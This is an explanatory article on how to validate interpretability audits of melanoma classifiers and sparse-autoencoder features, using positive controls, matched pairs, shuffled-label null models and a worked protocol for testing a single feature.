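Each of the first positive controls was a classifier trained to tell the quarter of training images ranked highest for a sign from the quarter ranked lowest. One control was for pigmentation and another for blue-whitish veil. Under a rule set in advance, each control's own sign had to have the largest positive effect, and a significant one, from at least three of the four starting points. The pigmentation control passed from all four, but the veil control failed from all four, so the audit was invalid by its own rule.

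The control was faulty. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil score of 0.5 or more, so the top and bottom quarters differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures. The classifier had mostly learned signs other than veil, and the audit gave larger effects for vascular structures and pigmentation than for veil. TCAV passed this control, but only because Rahman and colleagues had chosen its example images using the same veil scores that defined the control, so the examples and the control had the same flaw. The generator's veil setting also worked poorly, so even a better veil control might have failed.

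They then built four matched controls for each of the four signs whose settings worked best. They paired each image that scored high on a sign with one that scored low on it but had the same diagnosis and similar scores for the other six signs. The pairs differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the chosen sign and by at most 0.16 in any other. The audit identified the right sign in all 16 controls.

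But the same model had supplied the scores for the controls and for the generator's training, so a shared error could have produced this success. Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with scores from a second model. The audit passed all 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation. Regression structures had only 37 suitable pairs, fewer than the minimum of 50. The four controls for each sign used the same pairs, so the 12 passes count as three validated signs rather than 12 independent successes. The two scoring models had also learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they could still share some errors.

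TCAV identified the sign in 11 of the 16 matched controls from the first set. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of its weakness to the design of the convolutional networks. After their last layer, only averaging and a weighted sum with weights w remain, so the gradient is the same for every image:

S(x) = w · v for every x

The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1. This is a flaw, but it doesn't explain most of the failures. TCAV passed 11 of the 12 convolutional controls and failed on all four vision transformers, a different type of network.

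### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

To measure how often the audit finds a sign that isn't there, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which should have taught them nothing about melanoma. In 13% of the audit's tests on these classifiers, the effect was still positive and statistically significant. Under the rule for passing a control, four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

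Significance was a poor guide because the test treated each series of generated images as a separate observation. With enough series, the test can detect even a slight tendency in a particular classifier to respond to a setting. But a classifier trained on nonsense may respond consistently to darker images, so a significant response isn't evidence that it learned the sign.

The researchers found a better measure after seeing these results:

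margin = (effect of the target sign − largest effect of any other sign) / standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images

Dividing by the standard deviation matters because some shuffled-label classifiers gave almost the same logit to every image, which made their effects look small in raw logits. The largest effect for one of them was 2% of the typical value for melanoma classifiers before the division and 47% after it. Margins separated all eight pigment-network controls, all eight vascular controls and seven of eight pigmentation controls from every shuffled-label classifier. The regression controls had margins near zero, so the audit's success on that sign is much less convincing.

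### What the melanoma classifiers responded to

The main audit covered six melanoma classifiers trained on a public collection of skin images called ISIC 2020:

| Sign | Matched controls passed, first and second set | Average change in melanoma logit | Larger than in 95% of shuffled-label classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | 4 of 4, 4 of 4 | +2.77 | Yes, in five of six |
| Regression structures | 4 of 4, not testable | +2.17 | Yes, in five of six |
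| Vascular structures | 4 of 4, 4 of 4 | +0.29 | In two of six |
| Pigment network | 4 of 4, 4 of 4 | +0.05 | No |

Rahman and colleagues added nine retrained classifiers to the original six and found that raising pigmentation increased the logit in all 15, by 3.12 on average. Raising pigmentation also increased the logit in all six classifiers trained on another collection, by 4.01. When adjusted for each classifier's range of logits, the effect in the original six was about four times the average in the shuffled-label classifiers. The regression effect did not replicate in the second collection.

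The pigment-network result is more informative than an ordinary null result because the audit had found pigment network in every control that relied on it. The result seems to conflict with DeGrave's audit, in which an atypical network shifted three classifiers' predictions toward malignant, but the two experiments may have shown the classifiers different things. The highest value of Rahman's setting was supposed to represent an atypical network, but no dermatologist checked whether the generated images had one. The second scoring model was also barely better than chance at telling atypical networks from typical ones on another hospital's photographs.

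The settings also changed several signs at once. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the second model's pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations and its veil score by 7.2. A later analysis attributed only 3% to 18% of the pigmentation effect to the veil, and more of it to pigmentation itself and to overall color. However, all the measured changes together explained less than a third of the variation in the classifiers' responses. The analysis also suggested that these classifiers responded to vascular structures, but that other changes caused by the vascular setting partly canceled the response. Other changes could also have hidden a response to pigment network.

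### When the test can't detect an effect

Positive controls are equally useful with sparse autoencoders. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected latents from Pythia language models that were strongly associated with a particular next token, then removed each one. It counted the association as supported if predictions of that token worsened significantly more than other predictions did. This happened for 45% of the 405 latents it could test, compared with 0.5% of latents that fired about as often and as strongly but were associated with other tokens.

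It is tempting to conclude that the other 55% had no specific effect on their tokens. To check this, the experimenters also removed directions that they had calculated from the model's gradients and that should have affected the chosen token. In the two setups with the larger model, this often had the wrong relative effect, so a negative result there can't be trusted. In the two with the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the latents. If it were equally good at detecting the effects of real latents, and had almost no false positives, the true share would be

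0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

So missed effects of that size would explain only a little of the shortfall. But the test may miss latents more often than it misses directions chosen for their effect. Activating latents where they were normally inactive supported 65% of them across all four setups, so some latents that failed the removal test can still affect their token.

### Matching evidence to the claim

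Lamsiyah and colleagues set out the evidence that different claims about sparse-autoencoder features need. In slightly simplified form:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Selected examples that activate it | Correct predictions on unseen examples, both positive and negative | Tests with hard negatives and counterexamples; the description separates the feature from similar ones |
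| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Generalization and calibration; equal supervision for the methods compared; checks for confounding and leaked data |
| The feature has a role in the model's mechanism | Features that activate together, or changes in behavior without adequate controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Inputs that differ in the relevant meaning; controls for reconstruction error; tests of other pathways |
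| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Fair comparisons with other methods; tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Each rating applies to a claim in a particular setting, not to a whole paper's quality. The table doesn't include positive controls, but Rahman's experiment is a reason to add them wherever a negative result would matter.

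### Testing one feature

Suppose researchers want to claim that a melanoma classifier uses a particular feature to detect atypical pigment networks and raise the score. They could test the claim in five steps. (The numbers here are invented.)

In a blind labelling test with decoys, two dermatologists separately look at 20 sets of nine photographs. One set comes from the feature, and the other 19 are decoys made from the top images for random directions. The dermatologists don't know which set is which or what the classifier is for, and they may answer "no theme". If both describe an atypical network in the real set and in only one decoy, they probably wouldn't see one in just any set of photographs. If they describe it in ten decoys, their recognition of it in the real set is weak evidence.

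The researchers collect 50 new pairs of moles matched for color and size, in which only one mole has an atypical network. They predict that the feature will respond more strongly to that mole. It does in 44 pairs, compared with 25 expected by chance, so it is unlikely to detect only brown. They also test even networks, crossed hairs and ruler marks, in case the feature detects any mesh or any crossed lines. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing people's predictions with and without an explanation. A colleague who hasn't seen the label could try to predict the feature's responses from the original nine photographs. If he does as well as the researchers, the label has added nothing to the examples.

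**A null model.** The researchers train 20 copies of the classifier on shuffled diagnoses, find the feature in each that best matches an atypical network, and test it on the 50 pairs. If several copies also reach 44, the match could come from the structure of the photographs or from the network's earlier training on everyday images. If none does, then

p = (1 + 0) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.048

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) advises researchers to report which alternative a negative control represents. A model trained on shuffled diagnoses tests whether learning about melanoma made a difference, and a model with random weights tests whether any training did.

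Before removing the feature, the researchers predict in writing that this will lower the melanoma score more for moles with atypical networks than for their matched partners. The average change in logit is −0.9 for the first group and −0.1 for the second. Removing a random direction, in an edit of the same size, changes both by −0.1. This is good evidence against the explanations that the classifier encodes the network without using it and that any edit of this size would have the same effect. Writing down the direction beforehand matters because the researchers could also have easily explained a rise in the score afterwards, perhaps as the removal of a reassuring sign. They should also patch the whole layer, to rule out that the effect depends on a pathway the classifier normally leaves unused.

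A positive control uses two classifiers, one trained to detect atypical networks and the other to detect brown, both with matched pairs. The procedure should find a network feature that affects the first classifier's score and none that affects the second's. If it fails on the first, it may be unable to detect reliance on networks. If it finds a network feature that affects the second's score, it may be mistaking color for structure. The pairs need checking against a second set of labels, preferably from a dermatologist, to avoid repeating the problem with the veil control. Running this step before the others makes sense because a failure would save the dermatologists' time.

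The checks don't need much computing power. Rahman and colleagues trained 70 classifiers for their study, and all the audit runs used two fairly modest graphics cards. Suitable photographs are harder to find. In the second set of controls, 4,518 training images produced only 37 to 190 matched pairs for each sign. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one explanation method with their baseline would cost about £1,400 with lay participants, but dermatologists cost far more per hour.

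If two dermatologists each need two hours to label the sets and check the photographs, testing one feature takes four hours of work. Testing all 12,288 latents of an autoencoder like the one in the cancer-slide study would take about 49,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work for one person. The test is therefore practical only for the few features that an important claim depends on. Automated scoring can help choose them, if researchers also test some low-scoring features to find out what the scoring misses.
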